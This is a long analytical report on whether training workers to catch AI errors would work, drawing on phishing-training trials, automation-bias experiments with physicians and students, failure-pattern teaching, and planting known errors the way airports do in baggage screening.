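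Simulated phishing emails were very rare in the trials. The hospital in San Diego sent one a month, and someone who receives 20 emails each working day gets about 400 in that time. Checkers should be more willing to flag errors when errors are more common, so the phishing results are too pessimistic for AI models that err much more often than one time in 400, but not for models that are nearly always right.

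### What an AI error looks like

Phishing courses can teach people to check the sender's address or a link's destination, but AI errors often have no equivalent sign. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people respond to false answers from AI systems, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that correct and false answers can be equally fluent and confident. A reader may still notice a false answer if it contradicts itself or something they know, but a wrong delivery date, for example, looks exactly like a right one.

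Even in email, the kind of cue may matter less than courses assume. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues) tested 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 employees of the retailer Walmart. Overall, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking. An email with several obvious cues could still be easier to spot than an email with none. The financial technology firm's staff, for example, clicked on about twice as many of the hard emails as of the easy ones.

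Knowing which kinds of AI content tend to be wrong may be more useful than looking for surface cues. A worker who knows that a model often invents citations can check every citation, however convincing it looks. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising, but none of the studies they reviewed compared how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content. Because AI errors lack surface cues, the phishing trials overestimate how well training would work, at least for courses that teach people to recognise errors on sight.

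On the other hand, nobody designs AI errors to get past the person checking them. Design makes a large difference in phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), 54% of people clicked on personalised emails written by human experts and 54% clicked on those produced entirely by AI, compared with 12% in the control group. The four groups had only about 25 people each, so the percentages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points.

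Attackers also change their methods when staff learn to recognise the old ones. An AI system's errors may change when the developer updates the model, but not because the checkers have improved. What staff learn about the errors could therefore stay useful for longer, if the employer tells them when the model changes.

A phishing email succeeds partly because its story fits the recipient's work, and AI output nearly always fits because the worker asked for it. A nurse who requests a discharge letter has no reason to be surprised when one arrives, which makes an error in it harder to catch. The phishing results are still too pessimistic a guide to AI errors, because no one is trying to deceive the worker, but probably by less than the 42-point gap suggests.

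### What a check costs

Caution takes less effort with email than with AI output. Someone who doubts an email can usually ignore it safely, because the sender will probably write again if it matters. But ignoring a doubt about an AI output means accepting the output, so being cautious requires extra work.

The extra work can cancel out the benefit of using AI. Suppose an analyst receives 50 contract summaries a week, one of which is wrong, and needs 40 minutes to read each contract. She would have to spend about 33 hours checking them all to find one error. She will sensibly check only some of them, and a course that makes her better at reading contracts won't help her catch errors in the ones she doesn't check.

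Making answers easier to check seems to help. In the experiments Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the system cited its sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer seem complete without making it easier to check.

The phishing results are too optimistic a guide to how often staff will check AI output. Staff in the trials often failed to make a check that takes a few seconds, so there is little reason to expect staff to spend 40 minutes checking AI output unless their employer gives them the time.

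### When the worker cannot look up the answer

An employee can usually find out whether an email is genuine by phoning the supposed sender or asking the security team. The email itself also contains much of the evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails as phishing or genuine with 97.25% accuracy and never flagged a genuine one as phishing.

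Some AI output is as easy to check as an email. For example, a worker can compare an invoice total with the one on the original. But when the output is a judgment about whether a complaint is serious or an essay should pass, the worker may have only their own opinion to compare it with.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, studied a task of this kind with 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants. After a short training module, participants read a tutor's remarks to a student and decided whether they were effective praise, such as praise for effort rather than ability. In some rounds they worked alone, and in others they saw a judgement by GPT-4, with or without an explanation. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right 80% of the time.

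| Share of answers that were wrong | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, but its judgement not shown | 52% | 54% |
| AI wrong, and its judgement shown | 70% | 80% |
| AI right, but its judgement not shown | 25% | 22% |
| AI right, and its judgement shown | 18% | 11% |

The rows with the AI's judgement shown are averages over four versions of the display. Chen and colleagues report overall overreliance of 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for lay participants, but those averages include rounds where people saw no AI judgement.

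These items were hard, since people working alone got about half of them wrong. Seeing the AI's wrong judgement raised the tutors' error rate by about 18 percentage points and the lay participants' by about 26. The tutors rejected more of the AI's advice, both bad and good. When a rejected judgement is counted as a flag, both groups had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, so the tutors were more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Across all rounds, they were slightly less accurate than the lay participants (71.2% compared with 74.7%), and the AI alone would have scored 80%.

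Expertise may still help people check AI output, despite this result. The tutors averaged 22 years old and did no better than the lay participants when working alone, so the task may not have drawn on much that they knew. The right answers were also debatable. Two experienced tutors who helped set them agreed well but not perfectly, and a learning scientist had to resolve their disagreements.

As the AI improves, readiness to disagree leads people to reject more good outputs for each error they catch. If both groups behaved the same way with a system that made 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, the tutors would catch about six errors and wrongly reject 177 good outputs. The lay participants would catch about four and wrongly reject 106. People would probably adjust to a better system, but with sensitivity this low, they would reject fewer good outputs only by missing more errors. Where workers can't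 look up the correct answer, the phishing trials overstate what training can do.

### How soon a miss comes to light

Embedded phishing training gives feedback within seconds, but a worker who approves a wrong AI output may never find out, and so never learn from the mistake. A delay alone may not matter much, since the Swiss company's staff did well with training the next day.

People rely less on a system after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram and told them how many had failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

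Participants' bids fell by only six cents, which is quite a weak response. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates they had seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own prompts, which could have made the tool more or less reliable than in the demonstration.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones. The average bids were 23 cents after simple failures and 25 cents after complicated ones, which was not a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read about AI bid less when they had seen the tool fail on five simple diagrams. Most people, though, don't seem to be put off much more by a surprising mistake than by an understandable one.

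The experiment measured people's willingness to use a tool, not their ability to catch its errors, and they learned of every failure. At work, people see only the failures that somebody discovers. They also can't judge failures by how well the work seemed to go. In a car-choice experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people found searching with a language model more satisfying than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. The phishing record is therefore too optimistic a guide to any AI checking where missed errors stay hidden.

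### Whether people check without being asked

Like watching for phishing emails, checking AI output can be secondary to people's main work, as when a nurse signs an AI-drafted letter between patients. But an employer can also make checking AI output someone's job, with its own time and targets, which it can hardly do for each person's inbox.

Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of what people do when an adviser supplied by their own organisation gives them a wrong answer and nobody has told them to check. They separate scepticism, verification and reliance, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Only six of the 18 studies in their main table examined verification. Most measured whether people used the wrong answer, which doesn't show whether those who used it had failed to check it or had checked it badly.

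The indirect evidence suggests that people often don't check. In ordinary conversation, people seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that the review describes, 77 people used a language model to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The researchers had inserted plausible false information into the model's answers. The people who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs and started without reading the task properly. They sometimes hesitated over the false information but accepted it anyway, so a course that teaches people to be suspicious would not be enough for them.

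An employer's endorsement may make this worse. Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as reliable encourages people to treat its answers as already checked, though they note that the effect of an employer's branding is understudied. The effect would resemble one in the first Swiss trial, where some staff took the training page to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails.

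A duty to check also doesn't guarantee that people will do it. Lawyers must verify what they file, and looking up a case takes minutes. Yet by 14 May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were checked properly, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the database. But the cases show that a duty alone is not enough when the check is easy to skip. The phishing results are too pessimistic for people whose employer assigns them checking and gives them time for it, but about right for people who have to fit it in around other work.

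### What a phishing-sized gain would be worth

In an invented example, a team checks 1,000 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and catches half of the errors. If training raised its catch rate by 1.7 percentage points, an improvement like the hospital's, the team would catch about 10.3 errors on average instead of 10.

The hospital's other figure, a 9.5% reduction in the odds of failing, gives a slightly larger gain. At a catch rate of 50%, the odds of missing an error are 1, because the team misses one for each one it catches. Training would change the miss rate to

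1 × 0.905 = 0.905, and 0.905 ÷ 1.905 = 47.5%

so the team would miss 9.5 errors instead of 10 and catch about 0.5 more. At the hospital, the same change in odds was worth only a little over one point, because far fewer than half of the staff failed to begin with. A given change in odds moves a percentage most when it starts near 50%.

The benefit depends heavily on the base rate.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Caught before training | Extra caught, 1.7-point gain | Extra caught, 9.5% lower odds of a miss | Outputs checked for each extra error caught |
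|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | about 20,000 to 29,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.50 | about 2,000 to 2,900 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.7 | 2.5 | about 400 to 590 |

The table leaves out any extra false alarms. It also uses an initial catch rate of 50% however rare errors are, although the low-prevalence effect should lower that rate when errors are rare. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, reducing the share of pictures that contained tools from 10% to 2% raised the miss rate by 12 points, about seven times the gain from training assumed here.

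Neither 0.3 nor 0.5 is a forecast. Among hospital staff who had seen a training page, the estimated benefit was nearly six percentage points, which would mean catching about 1.2 more errors out of 20. AI users may also have more to learn than those staff, who already took a yearly security course. But the trial measured whether people avoided clicking, which they can do without opening an email, while catching an AI error requires reading the output.

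An employer would struggle to detect a gain as small as 1.7 points in its own records. For an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing trained and untrained staff, the employer would need each group to face about 13,600 errors. If 2% of outputs contain errors, each group would have to check about 680,000 outputs. Detecting a ten-point gain would take fewer than 400 errors, or about 19,000 outputs, per group.

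## Trials that trained people to catch AI errors

Phishing trials are only indirect evidence of what a course on AI errors would achieve. Some researchers have tested this kind of teaching directly, by giving people a lesson and then showing them AI output that is sometimes wrong. Most of these experiments were far smaller than the phishing trials. Many participants were students, online volunteers or doctors working through invented cases, and the test often came straight after the lesson. But several experiments also measured how people responded when the AI was right, whereas phishing trials rarely measure how people respond to genuine email.

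### General lessons about how AI works and fails

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The short text introduced ChatGPT and described its strengths. The full text also explained how ChatGPT predicts text, described its limits and risks with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave advice on using it. Students spent an average of 0.9 minutes on the short text and 4.3 minutes on the full one.

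The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each shown with a solution from ChatGPT. Four solutions were right and four were wrong, though the wrong ones looked trustworthy at first. For each puzzle, students could use ChatGPT's answer or choose from four others.

| | Short text | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

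Only the difference in the second row was significant. The full text nearly doubled underreliance and did not detectably reduce overreliance.

The result for wrong answers is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The researchers would have needed about 260 students in each group to reliably detect a true fall of seven points. The rise in rejected right answers is also imprecise and could be from about 2 to 33 points.

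If rejecting an answer counts as flagging it, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.73 for students who read the short text and about 0.37 for those who read the full text. With so few students, the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lesson helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 AI outputs, 20 of them wrong, those who had read the full text would catch about 1.4 more errors than those who had read the short one, but would also reject about 174 more good outputs. Real checkers would probably become less suspicious of a system that was usually right, but the few extra errors caught still wouldn't justify the number of good outputs rejected.

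The simplest explanation seems to be that the full text put students off ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because students should then have accepted fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones. But students did accept somewhat fewer wrong answers, and the experiment was too small to show whether that fall was smaller than the fall for right answers.

The students also struggled to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one from ChatGPT. Across both groups, they succeeded in only 22 of 69 cases, or 32%, while guessing among the four remaining options would give 25%. A worker who correctly doubts an AI output may be just as unable to fix it, so an employer also needs to tell staff whom to ask.

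Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance among university students. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short text reduced overreliance by warning people that a machine learning model's performance drops on unfamiliar data. This warning may have worked better because it told people when to be doubtful, which a general account of AI's limits does not do.

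Surveys that compare people by how much they already know about AI are less useful here. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But the study did not assign clinicians to learn about machine learning, and those who had learned about it may have differed in many other ways, just as people who finish phishing lessons differ from people who close them.

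### Physicians who had all been trained

The trial that looks most relevant to skilled workers can't show whether training works, because all its participants had already been trained. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

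Physicians who got error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with good advice, its first-choice diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the three with bad advice.

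Every physician had taken the course, and the researchers randomised only the errors. The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but not how untrained physicians would have done. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registry entry, says the aim was to measure how far doctors over-rely on ChatGPT. To test the course, the researchers would have had to give it to a random half of the physicians and then show flawed advice to both halves.

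The 14-point gap may also overstate how badly the errors misled people. The comparison group got correct advice on every case, so the gap includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. A group without AI would have separated these effects. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so most people chose to consult it even after spending 20 hours on its strengths and weaknesses.

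An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. All 60 physicians had received AI training, and the trial randomised whether they could use a language model. Medical schools have also started to teach the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised with a chatbot. It notes that there has been little evaluation of automation bias at this stage of medical training.

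*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had no training group, but it suggests that a course for clinicians should cover how to check whether a model's cited sources support its answer. The study analyses 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a language model's help. Physicians who had been right at first resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). They resisted it 92% of the time when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the model's answer, and 35% of the time when they judged that at least one did.

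This complicates a finding from the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, that people rely less on wrong answers when an AI system cites its sources. A physician told to check the citations might look at one, decide it supports the answer, and give up a correct diagnosis. Causation could also run the other way, since a physician who already finds the advice convincing may be more willing to say the source supports it. Either way, "check the source" is probably too crude a rule to teach by itself.

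### Telling people to be sceptical

Some employers may hope to avoid the expense of a course by simply telling staff to double-check the AI. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction with 131 people, about half of them students in a laboratory and half online volunteers. Participants sorted either abstract shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated. They did this first alone and then, in a second session, with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the advice so that they could control how often it was wrong. They told a randomly chosen group to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and gave the others neutral instructions.

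| | Neutral instructions | Told to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Right advice accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |

Telling people to be sceptical made almost no difference to how often they accepted advice. Peters and Scharlau also compared each person's sensitivity (d′) with and without advice. Right advice raised d′ by about 1.5 among people given neutral instructions and by about 1.4 among those told to be sceptical, and this difference is probably real. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.68 in the neutral group and 0.64 in the sceptical group, too small a difference to show that the instruction protected people from bad advice.

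The results varied between the four versions of the experiment. The instruction seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory but hinder those who sorted the same shapes online. The researchers could not explain the difference, and the effects were so small that it may be due to chance.

Other studies of warnings had mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no notice. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. But Bo and colleagues found that reminders to verify a language model's answers reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

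Peters and Scharlau point out that Bo and colleagues kept their reminder on the screen throughout, whereas their own participants read the instruction once at the start. That fits the Swiss phishing trial, in which being reminded seemed to matter more than the content of the lesson. But a permanent reminder changes the screen staff work on, so its success is little evidence that a one-time course would work.

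### Teaching people where a particular system fails

An employer can teach people which mistakes its own AI system tends to make, instead of teaching them that AI makes mistakes. Cabrera and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving people descriptions of the kinds of item an AI system tended to get wrong. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three subject areas. But the systems and descriptions were simulated, so the descriptions were accurate by design. An employer would first have to find out where its real system fails.

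Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to automate that step. They first recorded when people relied on an AI system's answers. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar items on which people had trusted the system where it was weak or ignored it where it was strong. A language model described each group, and the researchers taught these descriptions to new users as rules about when to rely on the system.

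People who took the lesson were 5.2% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in noisy images with an AI's help than people who did not. But the lesson had no effect on people who answered exam-style multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. Showing people the rules as recommendations during this second task, without the lesson, made them less accurate.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lesson had failed for the language model. One possibility was that the model's errors followed no pattern worth teaching. To check this, they defined two measures for any group of items that fit a pattern, such as "linear equations in one variable":

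coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Learning a pattern with low coverage won't help much, because the pattern covers few of the system's errors. Learning one with a low error ratio leads people to doubt many correct answers for each wrong one. Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one in three answers that fit the pattern was wrong.

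GPT-3.5 had five such patterns in a set of 4,900 school maths problems, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows a difficulty for employers, because someone who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would still have no guidance on nearly nine in ten of its errors.

Even so, learning one good pattern can help more than the phishing results suggest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, and staff learn a pattern with a coverage of 11.2% and an error ratio of 0.5. About seven outputs fit the pattern, and two of those are wrong. If staff check all seven properly, they will catch both errors. They would have caught about half of them without the pattern, so the gain is about one error per 1,000 outputs. That is roughly three times the gain from the hospital's 1.7-point improvement,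 and it takes very little extra checking.

Finding the patterns seems to be the harder part. Stringham and colleagues tested several automatic methods on data with known patterns, and the method from the earlier study did not identify them accurately. In most cases, it worked better to simply give a language model all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. People taught an inaccurate pattern would gain little from it. An employer with good records of past errors could instead have someone read through them to look for patterns.

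Stringham and colleagues also argue that the earlier study measured the wrong thing. It scored the accuracy of final answers, but someone who rightly distrusts the AI on a hard question may still not know the answer, as the Estonian students' results showed. Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether people could anticipate when the model would fail. The teaching helped people do this, although it had not improved the accuracy of people working with the AI.

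Anticipating a failure is useful in itself if staff can pass a doubtful output to an expert. But measuring this is more like giving a quiz than observing normal work, where people who know the failure patterns may not think of them.

### Teaching people how to use the tool

Many workplace AI courses mainly teach people to get better results from a tool, which may not help them catch errors. In a 2023 field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants at Boston Consulting Group some tasks within the AI's abilities and others beyond them. Some of the consultants had a short training in prompt engineering (how to word requests to a model). On a task that the AI got wrong, this training may have lowered their accuracy.

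If the effect is real, overconfidence is one plausible cause. People who have just learned to write good prompts may assume that a well-worded request will get a correct answer. Their prompts may also produce more polished wrong answers, which are harder to doubt. Either would be a reason not to count a prompting course as training in oversight.

A workshop for French schoolchildren that combined advice on prompting with practice in judging the answers had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, of whom 76 attended the two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models work and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups on exercises that each gave them a goal and a prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it,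 judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with help from a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, so that the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 66.7% | 51.5% |
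| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt with missing information | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

All of these differences were significant except the one for complete prompts. Trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The largest change was in follow-up questions, which more than doubled. This is encouraging because people can ask for more whenever an answer seems inadequate.

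Pupils who took the workshop still accepted about three quarters of the complete prompts, so it doesn't seem to have made them reject everything. It also isn't clear that they became better at telling good prompts from bad, because their d′ of 0.53 was not significantly higher than the other group's 0.28. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils to act on a problem once they had noticed it.

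The training may also have made unnecessary doubt less harmful. When untrained pupils replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4.3 points lower than when they accepted one. Trained pupils scored no lower when they did this. Similarly, a worker who redoes a correct AI summary wastes time but does no other harm if her own version is as good.

The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may already have differed in science ability. The researchers left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been keener. Their analysis also treated pupils as independent although classmates share teachers, which can make results look more certain than they are. Pupils were asked to notice an inadequate prompt or answer, not to find a false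 statement in a convincing answer. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which is most of what an employee checking AI output has to do.

### Practice on AI errors

Employers could also let staff practise on AI output and tell them afterwards which items were wrong. One experiment shows that seeing errors is not enough by itself. In the middle of Peters and Scharlau's second session, the accuracy of the advice fell from 90% to 75%, then 60%, then 45%, before recovering. The researchers expected this experience to make participants better at rejecting wrong advice, but it did not. Participants' average sensitivity (d′) was about 2.0 before the accuracy fell, 1.3 to 1.4 while it was low, and 2.0 again after it recovered.

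Participants reported less trust and more distrust once the accuracy had dropped to 60% and below, so they had noticed that something was wrong. Their distrust persisted after the accuracy recovered, but they went back to using the advice as before. The study varied how often the advice was wrong without teaching people why, so there may have been little for them to learn except that the AI could be unreliable.

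People don't always work out a pattern even when asked to. Before their study of automatic rules, Mozannar and colleagues had asked participants to describe for themselves where an AI system was much worse or much better than people. Only half did so accurately, and they went on to perform significantly better than the rest. Some of that gap may exist because people who are good at spotting patterns are good at the task anyway. But if half of a team would draw the wrong lesson from practice, the employer should probably explain the pattern after the exercise rather than rely on staff to discover it.

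The best evidence on feedback itself still comes from the false-news exercises, which improved players' sensitivity only slightly. The traffic light experiment suggests that feedback could help people more in catching AI errors if those errors follow a learnable pattern.

None of these experiments tested whether practice on one kind of AI error, such as invented citations, helps people catch another, such as wrong totals. Pupils in the French workshop practised on subjects other than science and still did better on science problems two days later. That is somewhat encouraging, but they were looking for much the same fault both times, a prompt that did not fit the task. Teaching specific failure patterns would be especially unlikely to carry over to other errors, because it directs people's attention to particular places.

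### How well the phishing predictions hold up

Judging by the phishing trials, a course on AI errors will have a small effect. The AI trials neither confirm nor refute this. In Estonia, the full text lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points and the instruction to be sceptical lowered it by 2, but either result could be due to chance. Onboarding improved accuracy with traffic lights by 5.2%, and the French workshop cut acceptance of bad prompts by 15 points. Some of these effects are larger than the hospital's 1.7 points, but everyone in the trained groups had the lesson shortly before the test, so it is fairer to compare them with the estimated six points among hospital staff who had seen a training page. Small experiments also tend to overestimate effects, since only a large difference stands out from chance. An employer would be unwise to plan for more than a modest gain from a general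 course, though teaching a well-chosen failure pattern might work better.

There is more support for the prediction that people will gain knowledge without changing their behaviour. Students in Estonia who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they took no longer to decide and were no better at judging which answers to reject. People who had learned a language model's failure patterns could anticipate its failures, but their answers were no more accurate. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people's use of the advice recovered even though their trust in it fell.

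People's ratings of their own AI knowledge are a particularly poor guide to whether training worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an online trial with American adults, 141 people played the part of a language model in training and then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in the control group. This puts the average trained person ahead of about 72% of the control group. That would look like a success on a course feedback form, but Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between what pupils said about their use and understanding of AI and how well they did on the science problems. Their workshop also changed what pupils did much more clearly than what they said about themselves, so a questionnaire could make a useful course look like a failure as easily as the reverse.

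Whether training makes people suspicious of everything seems to depend on the training. The Estonian text clearly increased rejection of right answers, and the instruction to be sceptical slightly reduced the benefit of right advice. The French workshop and Morrill and Noetel's text had no such effect. With so few trials, these differences could have causes other than the training. Puppart and Aru recommend that a course also explain what AI does well and which tasks it can be trusted with, which seems sensible. Mozannar and colleagues did this by teaching people rules for when to rely on the AI as well as when to ignore it.

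The prediction that the benefit will fade is untested. Among these trials, the longest stated gap between a lesson and a test that could show its effect was two days, in the French trial. Staff at the German surveying office had lost about half of their gain after four months, and knowledge of AI errors could fade just as fast. It could also go out of date when a developer updates the model, so that even staff who remembered every pattern would check the wrong outputs. GPT-4o, for example, had fewer failure patterns worth teaching than GPT-3.5.

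None of these trials measured what employees caught in their normal work months after a course. The consultants came closest to a real workplace, but their tasks were set for an experiment. The physicians knew they were in a study and had 75 minutes for six cases, so they could give each case more time and attention than many people can give an AI draft between other tasks. The direct evidence therefore comes mostly from people who had just been trained and had few competing tasks, and even they often improved little or not at all.

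## Planting known errors to train and test checkers

Staff who take a one-off course have to remember it until an error turns up, which may be months later. An employer can instead plant known errors among real AI outputs, so that staff practise during normal work and the employer can see what they catch. Airports do this with X-ray images of luggage, and psychologists have tested similar methods in laboratories. People generally catch more of the kind of error they have been shown, but they improve little at catching other kinds, and in some studies they also wrongly flag more good items.

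### From choosing an error to removing it

Suppose an accounts team checks payment records that a model drew up from suppliers' invoices. The employer first chooses an error to plant, ideally a copy of one of the model's real mistakes, such as recording €1,480 as €1,840, because invented errors may not resemble the ones the model makes. An employer with no record of past mistakes can collect some by having someone carefully recheck a sample of finished work.

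The employer then grades the error's difficulty. Advance guesses are unreliable, as the researchers in the Washington phishing trial found. It is better to measure how often people miss the error in practice:

difficulty = times missed ÷ times shown

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) used this measure for planted threats at a European airport. The airport had shown each threat image at least 29 times in a year, and about 376 times on average. If people miss an item in 12% of 376 showings, its true miss rate is probably between 9% and 16%. If they miss it at the same rate over 29 showings, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 28%. A small team will never see one error hundreds of times, so its employer would do better to grade whole types of error, such as swapped digits or wrong suppliers.

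Next, software puts the false record into the team's queue at an unpredictable time, in the same format as the other records. It logs whether the checker opened the record, what they did with it and whether they found the planted error. If a checker sends the record back because the supplier's name looks unfamiliar but doesn't notice the swapped digits, that shouldn't count as a catch. Approving a record without opening it should count as a miss. Phishing tests handle this badly because they count an unopened email as a pass. At the university in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, staff opened only 35% of the simulated emails for which the platform tracked opening, so many of those who passed had made no decision about the email.

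Once the checker has decided, the software shows them that the error was planted and where the invoice contradicts the record.

The last step is to remove the planted error before it does harm. This is easier at an airport, where the planted gun exists only on the screen. A planted payment record could lead to a real payment, so the software must hold it until the checker has decided, then replace it with the correct record whatever the decision. If the checker has queried the amount with the supplier, someone has to withdraw the query. For outputs that take effect at once, such as a drug dose sent to a ward, employers should plant errors only in fictitious or closed cases. They also need to check daily that no planted record is left in the system.

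### Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Many airports use Threat Image Projection (TIP), which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of real passengers' bags. Screeners see threats more often than they would without TIP, and they get feedback they would otherwise rarely get. TIP also measures their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few of the planted threats to take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the planted threats.

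Screeners might not detect real threats at the same 88% rate, because some planted threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% were rated unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, the scene made no sense, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

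There is little public evidence on whether TIP makes screeners better at their job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted TIP may have improved in other ways at the same time, and outsiders can't easily check because TIP performance data are classified.

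### Bursts of frequent targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried to counter it by interrupting a search for weapons in X-ray images with short bursts in which weapons were common. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the design in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Participants checked 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a weapon, without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images. Half of the images in the bursts contained a weapon, and participants got feedback on every image. The bursts worked, and participants missed rare weapons no more often than common ones.

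However, participants also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity hardly changed. The bursts also added 400 images to check and 200 planted weapons, all to help people find 20 other weapons. Even so, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this was the only one of seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried that increased detection of rare targets. The unsuccessful methods included forcing people to respond more slowly.

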